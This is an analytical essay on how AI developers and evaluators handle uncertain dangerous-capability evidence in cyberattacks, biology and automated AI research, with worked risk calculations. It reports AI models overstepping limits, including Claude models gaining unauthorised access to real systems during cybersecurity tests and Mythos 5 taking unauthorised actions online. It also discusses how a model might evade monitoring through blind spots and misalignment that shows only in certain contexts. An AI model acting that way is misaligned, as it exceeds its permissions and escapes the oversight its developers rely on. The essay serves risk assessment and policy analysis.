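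At 60%, Mythos Preview may also be past the point where success on this network accelerates. The curve for a better-defended network would start at a higher level of capability. Total harm is the sum of the curves for all the networks attackers might target, so its shape depends on how many valuable targets lie just beyond the reach of current models, which can't be measured on the simulated network.

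To estimate harm in dollars, Anterola and colleagues start by assuming that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure, which includes the cost of defence, comes from research that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined British and American victim surveys with data on security spending. By contrast, victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024.

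The researchers estimate that AI would add about $68 billion a year if the public had access to a model like Mythos Preview and defences did not improve. Nearly three quarters of that, $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. If defensive AI prevented 75% of this part, the total would fall to about $31 billion. The researchers think defenders' AI is most mature against these common attacks, but they present this as a judgement, not a measurement.

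Their added-harm estimate is proportional to the baseline, so widening the baseline's interval without moving its average would leave expected harm unchanged. They calculate harm at only one level of capability, so the result doesn't show whether harm is accelerating. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little data on how much harm AI has caused. Numerical models have the advantage that people can check them later. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, researchers would have to revise it.

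The evidence moderately favours a convex curve for complex intrusions into well-defended networks, at least while most attempts fail. For phishing and other common crimes, which already succeed without AI, a straight line or a curve that levels off seems more plausible, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Biological weapons

When Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biology, they found too little data to set a threshold. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can observe how often people attempt them, how often an attempt succeeds at every stage or how much harm results. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks. Biology also has no test like the simulated network that covers the whole process, leaves room for higher scores and has outside validation.

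Some stages of the process depend mainly on information, and others depend on materials and practical skill. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of three informational stages and a 5% chance at each of two physical ones. The chance of completing all five is about one in 3,200. An AI model that makes the informational stages certain to succeed raises it to one in 400, and further advice on those stages can't raise it higher. But if AI then raises the chance at each physical stage from 5% to 50%, the overall chance becomes one in four.

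Harm could therefore level off for a while and then rise steeply. Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers still hold but are weakening as AI systems start to guide laboratory work in real time and operate equipment. They also warn that treating each physical stage as a single obstacle understates the risk when there are several ways around it.

AI helps with the informational part. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours to solve complex problems on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

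The strongest evidence about practical work is the randomised laboratory trial that CSIS cites, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks, 153 novices worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory, on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and half also had leading AI models from mid-2025 with their safety filters turned off.

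Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be between about 1.6% and 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI more than doubled novices' chances. It was designed for much higher success rates and ended up with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

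Pooling all five tasks for a more precise result, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. If AI helps people get further before they fail, improving it could eventually produce many more complete successes, as it did on the simulated network. But the same pattern would appear if final success were kept low by some practical skill that AI can't teach. A single trial with models of roughly one generation can't distinguish the flat start of a convex curve from a ceiling.

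The trial doesn't give an upper bound on the danger either, because its participants were novices and the models are now well over a year old. It also leaves out difficulties a real attacker would face, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one process.

Test scores had suggested a larger effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, partly because they can ask more precise questions.

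The evidence on experts is also mixed. In Anthropic's trials, which Anterola and colleagues summarise, Claude Opus 4 multiplied experts' scores for written protocols by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without uncertainty intervals, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance.

A newer and larger study covers more kinds of weapon but involves no laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 people with little or no relevant training to write attack plans, with or without an unreleased Amazon model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as a material benefit only if it was statistically significant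 and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model and for plans they revised with it.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. In chemistry, experts judged that 69% of the sampled model-assisted work showed expert-level instruction, yet the model produced no material benefit. Better advice doesn't necessarily lead to a better plan or a successful attack. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of whether they would work remain untested. Amazon added safeguards in response to the radiological result, and when the team retested the model, it no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

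Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 forecasters with strong track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to estimate the risk in 2028 of an outbreak of human origin, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate rose with novices' success rate, from 0.3% if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that 5% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, to 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did.

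These three points lie almost on a straight line. If a repeat trial were equally likely to find a 5% or a 50% success rate, the average risk would be 0.8%, compared with about 0.76% if the rate were known to be 27.5%. The forecasters expected the risk to only about double if novices' success rate rose fivefold, perhaps because many possible outbreaks, such as those caused by laboratory accidents, don't depend on novices.

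However, the survey covers only the link between novices' success and harm. Success could still accelerate as models improve, which would make the overall curve convex too. The forecasters also overestimated success in the trial itself. Their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure.

For novices using models like those of 2025, the evidence favours a low and fairly flat curve, but only tentatively, because the trial's interval is wide. For better models or more skilled users, the evidence doesn't favour any particular shape. The argument from multiple stages gives some reason to expect harm to rise faster if AI starts to remove the practical barriers, but nobody has measured how close AI is to doing that.

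### Harms without a track record

There is even less evidence about AI that automates AI research. Anterola and colleagues consider it infeasible to model the resulting harm, because nothing like it has happened before, and propose monitoring the speed of AI progress instead. Harm might accelerate sharply if each improvement in AI made the next one come sooner, or level off if researchers ran short of computing power or had to wait for slow experiments, but there is no data for plotting either curve.

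Expected-harm models also leave out disasters that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the main weakness of current AI risk analysis, and that inferring future risks only from past experience makes it worse. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. They expect the exercise to lower some fears as well as raise others, since a scenario can turn out to be implausible once it is written out in detail.

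The omission affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. If a model includes only a fixed list of attacks, its estimate of harm will level off once AI can carry out all of them, even if a more capable system could do damage that the list doesn't include.

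## What developers did when the results were unclear

Since 2025, the largest AI developers have repeatedly had to rate or release models that they couldn't place clearly above or below a danger threshold. A precaution alone is little evidence of why a company took it. Suppose a set of safeguards costs 5 units, and a model above the threshold would do 100 units of harm without them. Anyone who thinks the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 5% will want the safeguards, whether they expect harm to accelerate, dislike ambiguity or think that developers bear the burden of proof. The reasons a company gives, and whether it changes its risk estimate as well as its safeguards, are better evidence of its position.

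### Safeguards adopted as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it switched on AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include tighter security around the model's weights and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training with such weapons. It hadn't determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. In one of its trials, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as with the internet alone. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day without the extra safeguards.

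Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 follows the burden-of-proof position, as its policy then required. The company acted as if the model were more dangerous than the tests implied, while leaving open whether it was.

OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High in biology and turned on the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it took the same approach to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In both cases OpenAI was stricter than the wording of its framework required.

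In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off Google DeepMind's early warning for help with cyberattacks during testing. The company judged that the model hadn't reached the dangerous level but that a successor might within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The uncertainty was more about a future model than the present one, and because the warning was set below the dangerous level, the company had time to prepare.

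The companies released all these models to the public, with added filters and security because they were unsure what the models could do. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, so the safety of the release depended less on the models' capabilities and more on whether the filters worked, which was also uncertain.

### A survey in place of saturated tests

Anthropic had no equally ready precaution for AI that automates AI research. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from such automation. The model had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests, and The Memo's *Special edition* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that the tests no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the next level of autonomy. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

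The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest probability participants could choose was "<50% chance". Eleven chose it and five gave other answers. Anthropic contacted the five and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had changed their minds on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

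METR also objects that the lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who each put it at 0.1%, and only a figure closer to 0.1% would support "very low". METR suggests adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, which can correct mistakes that overstate the risk but miss those that understate it. Suppose that 4 of 16 staff think the model meets the threshold and 12 don't, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question. Six people then answer yes, three of them by mistake. Follow-up questions correct those three but not the one person who answered no by mistake, so the survey ends with three yeses instead of four. METR considered this a minor issue. The summaries it saw gave it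 no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

People may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster, although it had slowed them down. According to The Memo, estimates of the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

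Even a perfect answer to the survey's main question would have left a gap in the argument. METR points out that progress could accelerate dramatically without AI fully replacing researchers, if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the data while people still chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a scientific field. The absence of such reports is evidence that the model can't do this. For example, if someone had initially given a 10% chance that the model could automate a field, and an 80% chance that such automation would have been reported by now, the absence of reports would lower the 10% to about 2%. METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's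 original report.

Anthropic had some further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR saw this evidence privately and found it meaningful but not sufficient. The months of public use came after Anthropic published its rating. In February, the loss of Anthropic's main tests changed neither the rating nor the safeguards, so the decision follows none of the cautious positions. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the survey couldn't have shown that.

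By June, METR's own tests were also becoming inadequate. METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR had seen the model misread complicated instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. The results also fitted the trend across earlier models, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence of this. This approach follows the advice of people who think uncertainty doesn't always move estimated risk in the same direction, but a model that broke the trend would be the hardest to recognise this way.

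### From "very low" to "low"

The clearest case of a developer raising a risk rating because of uncertainty concerns misalignment, where the doubt is about a model's behaviour as well as its hidden capabilities. Anthropic calls a model's processing misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the principles Anthropic trains it on). Capability tests can't settle how large this risk is, because a model that is able to sabotage its developer's work might never try, or might try only when it expects nobody to notice.

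In April 2026, Anthropic rated the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, it still rated the risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". The August Risk Report, which covers models up to 15 July, raised the rating to "low".

Several incidents in cybersecurity tests had become public in the meantime. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three that the company disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards against hacking for the tests, and a misconfigured environment at an outside company let them reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed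 the records of that incident when it published the Risk Report.

Anthropic found its three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found a fourth, from January, among transcripts the search had missed.

Anthropic's argument about misalignment divides the risk into three parts: known misalignment, undetected severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and undetected severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. For each part, Anthropic considers how likely the problem is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm other defences would fail to stop. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk rating of "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had increased, and cited the incidents.

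The incidents all suggest that the models may be worse behaved than Anthropic had believed. This wording doesn't fit them well, because taken literally it sounds like a wider spread around an unchanged estimate. Widening the spread evenly would also require some new reason to think the models might be better behaved, and the incidents don't provide one.

The known incidents are direct evidence of worse behaviour, so the average risk estimate should have moved too, though it is hard to judge how far. Anthropic thinks the misbehaviour it knows about comes mainly from models pursuing the tasks they were given, not from a hidden aim. Mowshowitz worries that the company relies too heavily on this distinction.

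The change is best described as a weakened argument. Part of Anthropic's case, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before succeeding, and that monitoring would catch it at least once. Suppose the model thinks about the plan 50 times and monitors have a 10% chance of catching it each time. It then escapes notice 0.5% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance that the monitors can't detect that kind of activity at all, it escapes about 10.5% of the time. The incidents made such a blind spot more credible, since one of them went unnoticed from January until August.

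This reading also explains how an argument can support "very low" while the right rating is "low". Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% if the argument is sound and 10% if it is flawed. Someone 95% confident in the argument should estimate a chance of just under 1%. If the incidents cut that confidence to 85%, the estimate rises to 1.9%. If "very low" means below 1%, the rating has to change, even though the argument still supports 0.5%.

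Anthropic didn't publish figures like these, so outsiders can't tell whether its estimate crossed the threshold or fell short and Anthropic raised the rating out of caution. If Anthropic did raise the rating, it should have applied that caution to the decision instead.

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic didn't need to appeal to uncertainty. Anthropic claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can't be very low if one of its parts is low. Anthropic also describes the expected harm from known misalignment, and from hidden misalignment in particular contexts, as "low", but it argues separately that defences would probably stop most of that harm, so what remains could still be very low. It makes no such argument for deliberately engineered misalignment. The objection is sound if "low" means the same thing each time, but Mowshowitz also doubts that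 these labels have strict definitions.

He thinks the risk is at least "low" and leans towards "medium". Even if he accepted all of Anthropic's claims, he would choose "low" because the whole way of modelling the risk might be wrong. He also ended up somewhat less reassured than before, because he had expected stronger arguments and assumed that Anthropic had presented its best ones.

It is hard to find an action that followed from the new rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was keeping its most capable model internal but not slowing development broadly. Anthropic first rolled out Model 2 only in parts of the company with better controls. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it may be specialised for internal work or might help competitors. The decision therefore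 isn't good evidence that Anthropic withheld the model because of doubt about misalignment.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could examine Anthropic's reasoning but could not independently check the monitoring records it depends on.

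### The automated-research threshold

In the same August report, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. It now had a better test than the survey, called CoBench, which measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic had already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. CoBench could still measure improvement, unlike the saturated tests, and it had a stated danger level, which the survey lacked.

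Anthropic's threshold, however, is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and a model can contribute to that without replacing anyone. In its public report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

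In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR had studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

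METR's central finding was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the speed-up follows a lognormal distribution, its median is about 1.97, its mean is slightly above 2, and the chance that it exceeds the threshold of 2 is about 48%. The best guess is therefore below the threshold if one uses the median and above it if one uses the mean.

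A developer that had to be 95% confident that the speed-up was below two would need a much lower estimate. If METR's range covers 95% of the probability, a developer with a range that wide would need a median below about 1.4. Mowshowitz notes that a September system card had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. Under the standard that Anthropic applied to Opus 4 in 2025, the company would probably have had to start treating its models as having crossed the research threshold by September, and perhaps in July.

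Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but hadn't taken part in the study or seen the redacted evidence. She calculates that doubling the pace of progress would at first require researchers to get four to nine times as much done, and perhaps ten times as much today, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done. This gives her estimate some support, but METR's criticism of the February survey also applies to reports like these.

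That same week, Anthropic had written in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Before the end of the month, it judged that the threshold had been met. It acted on a forecast instead of waiting for proof, but only after its own central estimate had been close to the threshold for months.

METR could call the risk low and still think that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the threshold is an early warning. Anthropic is most concerned about a runaway process in which automated research multiplies effective computing power by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Doubling the pace of progress makes that process more likely but is far less extreme. A 48% chance that Anthropic had crossed the threshold is therefore compatible with low expected harm from the July models, if the warning leads to better protection before later models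 arrive.

### Biology, and how evenly companies treated doubt

In August, Anthropic also retrospectively raised its February rating of the risk from established chemical and biological weapons from very low to low. It had discovered that traffic from contractors who gave feedback on its models had run without the biology filters for almost a year. According to Mowshowitz, this involved roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The discovery lowered confidence in the safeguards, not in the capability tests. As with the cybersecurity incidents, much of the concern was about similar gaps that nobody had found.

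Anthropic kept the rating for novel weapons at "low" while acknowledging substantial uncertainty. It estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a given well-resourced group attempts to build such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The overall estimates it cites range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the result of multiplying these three probabilities together for ten such groups.

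If each of the three factors is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom of its range, the average risk is about 0.4% per decade when the factors vary independently, and about 1% when they are all high or all low together. Mowshowitz says that groups that believed they could succeed would be much more likely to try, which is a reason to expect some connection between the factors. He also thinks the estimates for attempts and use are too low.

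In September, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower of two danger thresholds, CB-1, and below the higher one, CB-2, despite doubts about both. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same month, also treats that model as reaching CB-1. In November, Anthropic judged that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that tests of this kind would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

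Even within biology, Anthropic applied a stricter burden of proof to the lower threshold than to the higher one. The potential harm is greater at the higher threshold, so doubt should count for more there. Anthropic partly made up for this with its tighter limits on access to sensitive biology, which made its actions more cautious than its classifications.

The August report also treated a loss of confidence unevenly. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment but left its rating for automated research unchanged. One fair defence is that the cybersecurity incidents were evidence that something had gone wrong, whereas a saturated test only removes a reason for reassurance. Another is that the research risk was already rated "low", and the next rating up would have been a stronger claim. But Anthropic had more than an absence of evidence on automated research, since its central estimate was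 just below two and it acknowledged a chance that the true figure was above two.

Companies also acted differently from one another. In August, OpenAI tightened its safeguards because Astra "may meet" its Critical level. Anthropic could have made a similar statement about the research threshold based on its private estimate that month, but it didn't treat the threshold as crossed. The two risks are different, and OpenAI's models had just broken into another company's systems, so this is stronger evidence that the companies acted differently than that they disagree in principle.

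Part of the explanation may be whether suitable safeguards already existed. Biology filters were ready or nearly ready when Anthropic and OpenAI decided to treat their models as dangerous in 2025. For automated research, Anthropic planned to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment systematically, and get better at bypassing its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. Mowshowitz judges that in August it was not close to finishing all of these. A company in that position can't respond to doubt by turning on safeguards it already has, and conceding that it may have crossed the threshold means admitting that the planned protection isn't in place.

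## What caution costs and how it changes the incentive to measure

If uncertainty about a model's capabilities raises its estimated risk, the extra precautions are wasted whenever the model turns out to be safe. But the developer also has a reason to measure what the model can do. Whether this does more good than harm depends largely on how easily anyone can reduce the uncertainty.

### The price of a better test

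In the earlier example, a model has either a 1% or a 7% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, with both probabilities equally credible, and a safeguard priced at 45 units removes the harm. A developer that goes by expected value releases the model without the safeguard, for an average loss of 40. If a perfect test first showed which probability was right, the developer would release without the safeguard at 1%, for an expected loss of 10, and buy the safeguard for 45 at 7%. The average loss would fall to 27.5, so the test is worth up to 12.5.

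In economics, the *value of information* is how much learning something is expected to improve a decision. Testing an AI system's capabilities has this value only if the result might change a decision, such as whether to use a safeguard, so the value depends on what the safeguard costs.

| Cost of safeguard | Best choice without a test | Average cost without a test | Average cost with a perfect test | Value of the test |
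|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Buy | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 25 | Buy | 25 | 17.5 | 7.5 |
| 45 | Release | 40 | 27.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | Release | 40 | 35 | 5 |
| 80 | Release | 40 | 40 | 0 |

A test that costs 5 is worth running when the safeguard costs between 20 and 60. Outside that range, the developer should release or restrict without testing.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the safeguard costs 45, a test that identifies the right probability 80% of the time is worth 6.5. A test that is right less than about 58% of the time is worth nothing, because the expected harm would be below 45 even after an alarming result, and the developer would still release.

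The value of the test also grows with the uncertainty. A perfect test would be worth only 2.5 if the two accounts put the probability at 3% and 5%, but 17.5 if they put it at 0% and 8%, even though the average is 4% in every case. So even a developer that refuses to let uncertainty raise its risk estimate has good reason to spend more on testing when it is less certain.

Good tests of advanced models take time and the developer's cooperation. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it had access to the model for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. METR thought a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 in June would have needed more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

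### Waiting when a release can't be undone

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back weights that it has published for anyone to download. Waiting for evidence is therefore more valuable before publishing weights.

Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 50 over its useful life and expected harm of either 10 or 70, with equal odds. No safeguard is available. Both benefits and harm build up evenly over that time, and evidence that settles which harm figure is correct will arrive a tenth of the way through.

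- Publishing the weights now gains 10 on average, the benefit of 50 minus the average harm of 40.
- Waiting for the evidence gains 18. If the news is good, the developer publishes and gets nine tenths of a net gain of 40. If it is bad, the developer doesn't publish.
- Releasing the model on the developer's servers now gains 19. If the news is good, the full net gain is 40. If it is bad, the developer withdraws the model after a net loss of 2.

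Waiting is therefore much better than publishing the weights immediately, but slightly worse than a release the developer can reverse. The estimate and the uncertainty are the same in all three cases.

Delaying release for up to half of the model's useful life would be worthwhile. That may not be long, since Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all appeared within six months. Waiting helps only if someone is running a test that could change the decision. Otherwise, the developer loses the benefits of an earlier release.

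A release on the developer's servers isn't fully reversible either, because withdrawing the model doesn't undo help someone has already received with a weapon. In the example, if more than 9 of the 70 units of harm came in the first tenth of the model's life, waiting would be the best of the three options.

### Who pays for not knowing

These calculations assume that whoever pays for the test also bears the harm, but most of the harm would fall on outsiders. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm would face an expected loss of 1 or 7. It would never pay 45 for the safeguard, so it would gain nothing from the test.

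A regulator can change this. Suppose the developer bears none of the harm but has to pay for the safeguard when the rules require it. A lenient rule requires the safeguard only if a test shows that the 7% account is right. The developer then pays nothing if it doesn't test and an average of 22.5 plus the price of the test if it does, so it saves money by not testing.

Under a strict rule, the developer needs the safeguard unless a test shows that the 1% account is right. The cost without a test is now 45, while the cost with one is still 22.5 plus the price of the test, so the developer will pay up to 22.5 for the test.

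The total cost to everyone, including harm, is 40 under the lenient rule. Under the strict rule it is 27.5 plus the price of the test if a perfect test exists, and 45 if no useful test does. In this example, penalising uncertainty does more good than harm if a perfect test exists and costs less than 12.5. If nobody knows how to build a useful test, the penalty leads to a safeguard that costs 5 more than the harm it prevents. So the incentive argument for strictness is weakest for abilities that nobody can yet measure, although those may be the ones that worry people most.

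The strict rule can also encourage developers to spend money on the wrong things. A developer would pay 20 for a test even though buying the safeguard without testing would have cost less in total across everyone affected. The developer would gain even more from a test so easy that every model passes, because that would save it the full 45. Someone other than the developer therefore needs a say in which tests count.

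Anthropic may have had too little reason to resolve its doubts about whether a model meets its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1, identified a task released on 28 May 2026 as the newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic had kept the model below CB-2 despite its doubts, so it didn't need a better test to avoid the higher classification. But a three-month gap between new tests is weak evidence of a poor incentive, since tests of whether a model can replace world-leading specialists are also hard to build.

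### When silence reveals the answer

Developers may have results that they don't publish. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that sceptical readers can sometimes pressure people into disclosing such information even when no law requires it.

Suppose four developers have models with a 1%, 3%, 5% and 7% chance of causing a disaster. Each knows its own figure and can prove it, and each wants outsiders to think its model is safe. If all four say nothing, outsiders assume the average, 4%. The developers at 1% and 3% gain by publishing, so they do. Outsiders then assume an average of 6% for the remaining two, so the developer at 5% publishes too. Only the developer at 7% is left, so outsiders can infer its figure even if it says nothing.

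The result depends on several conditions that often fail for AI. One is that outsiders must know the developer has the information. If each developer had only an even chance of having run the test, outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent developer had a bad result or no result. They would assume about 4.7% for any silent developer, so developers at 5% and 7% could both stay silent and pass as untested. A rule requiring companies to say which tests they had run would prevent this.

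Publishing must also have no drawbacks for the developer. If the published details helped competitors, and this hurt each developer as much as looking 1.5 percentage points more dangerous, the developer at 5% would stay silent along with the one at 7%. Outsiders would then be wrong to treat silence as proof of the worst case.

Readers also have to be able to check what a developer publishes, and to be sceptical when it publishes nothing. A regulator might do both, but most customers probably won't, so a developer that sells mainly to such customers has less to fear from publishing nothing.

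### Blocked users and inflated ratings

Much of the burden of caution falls on legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched Claude Fable 5 with automated filters that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, Opus 5. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately included questions that were very likely harmless, and it expected this to frustrate people with ordinary medical or educational questions. It accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because waiting for better filters would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

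In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter and cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. If the mix of questions was the same, Anthropic had decided that the model could answer roughly 85% of the questions the first filter diverted. The new filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

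We can't tell from an 85% cut how often the filters stop innocent users. It could mean a fall from 40 in every 100 questions to 6, or from 10 in every 1,000 to one or two. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the share of cases triggering the model's safety filters on a benchmark called FrontierBench fell from 42% to 5%. Opus 5's filters still block requests to search compiled programs for security flaws. Attackers use this technique more often than defenders, but some people have innocent reasons for it.

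The right margin depends on how much harm a missed malicious request could do. Suppose that 10 in every million biology requests are malicious. A wide filter catches 95% of them and diverts 5% of innocent requests, while a narrow filter catches 90% and diverts 0.75%. Per million requests, the wide filter diverts about 42,500 more innocent requests and stops an average of 0.5 more malicious ones. If each diversion costs an innocent user $1, the wide filter is worth using when answering a malicious request causes more than $85,000 of expected harm. A one in 100,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion catastrophe is $1 million of expected harm, while a one in 10 million chance is only $10,000. Nobody can measure those chances well enough to choose between the two filters with confidence.

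Still, starting with the wide filter is easier to defend than keeping it. Anthropic could loosen the filter once it knew more, but it couldn't take back an answer that helped someone make a weapon. Fable 5 also reached users in other fields sooner than if Anthropic had held it back.

Caution can also make risk ratings less useful. Suppose two of ten models are dangerous, and evaluators rate those two and two safe ones as "high". A model with that rating has an even chance of being dangerous. If the evaluators become more uncertain and rate all ten as "high", the chance drops to one in five, the same as for a model picked at random. A regulator with enough money to investigate four models could no longer use the ratings to choose which four. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting their confidence separately from the rating.

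### If rivals release anyway

A developer may object that holding back its model would achieve little because a competitor will soon release a similar one. On this argument, a release should be judged by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds to what would happen anyway.

Suppose a model would cause 40 units of expected harm, spread evenly over two years, and there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equally capable, unprotected model after three months. If attackers can easily switch to the rival's model, a safeguard on the first model prevents the 5 units of harm in the first three months and, on average, 7 of the remaining 35. That is a total of 12 units, compared with up to 40 if there were no rival.

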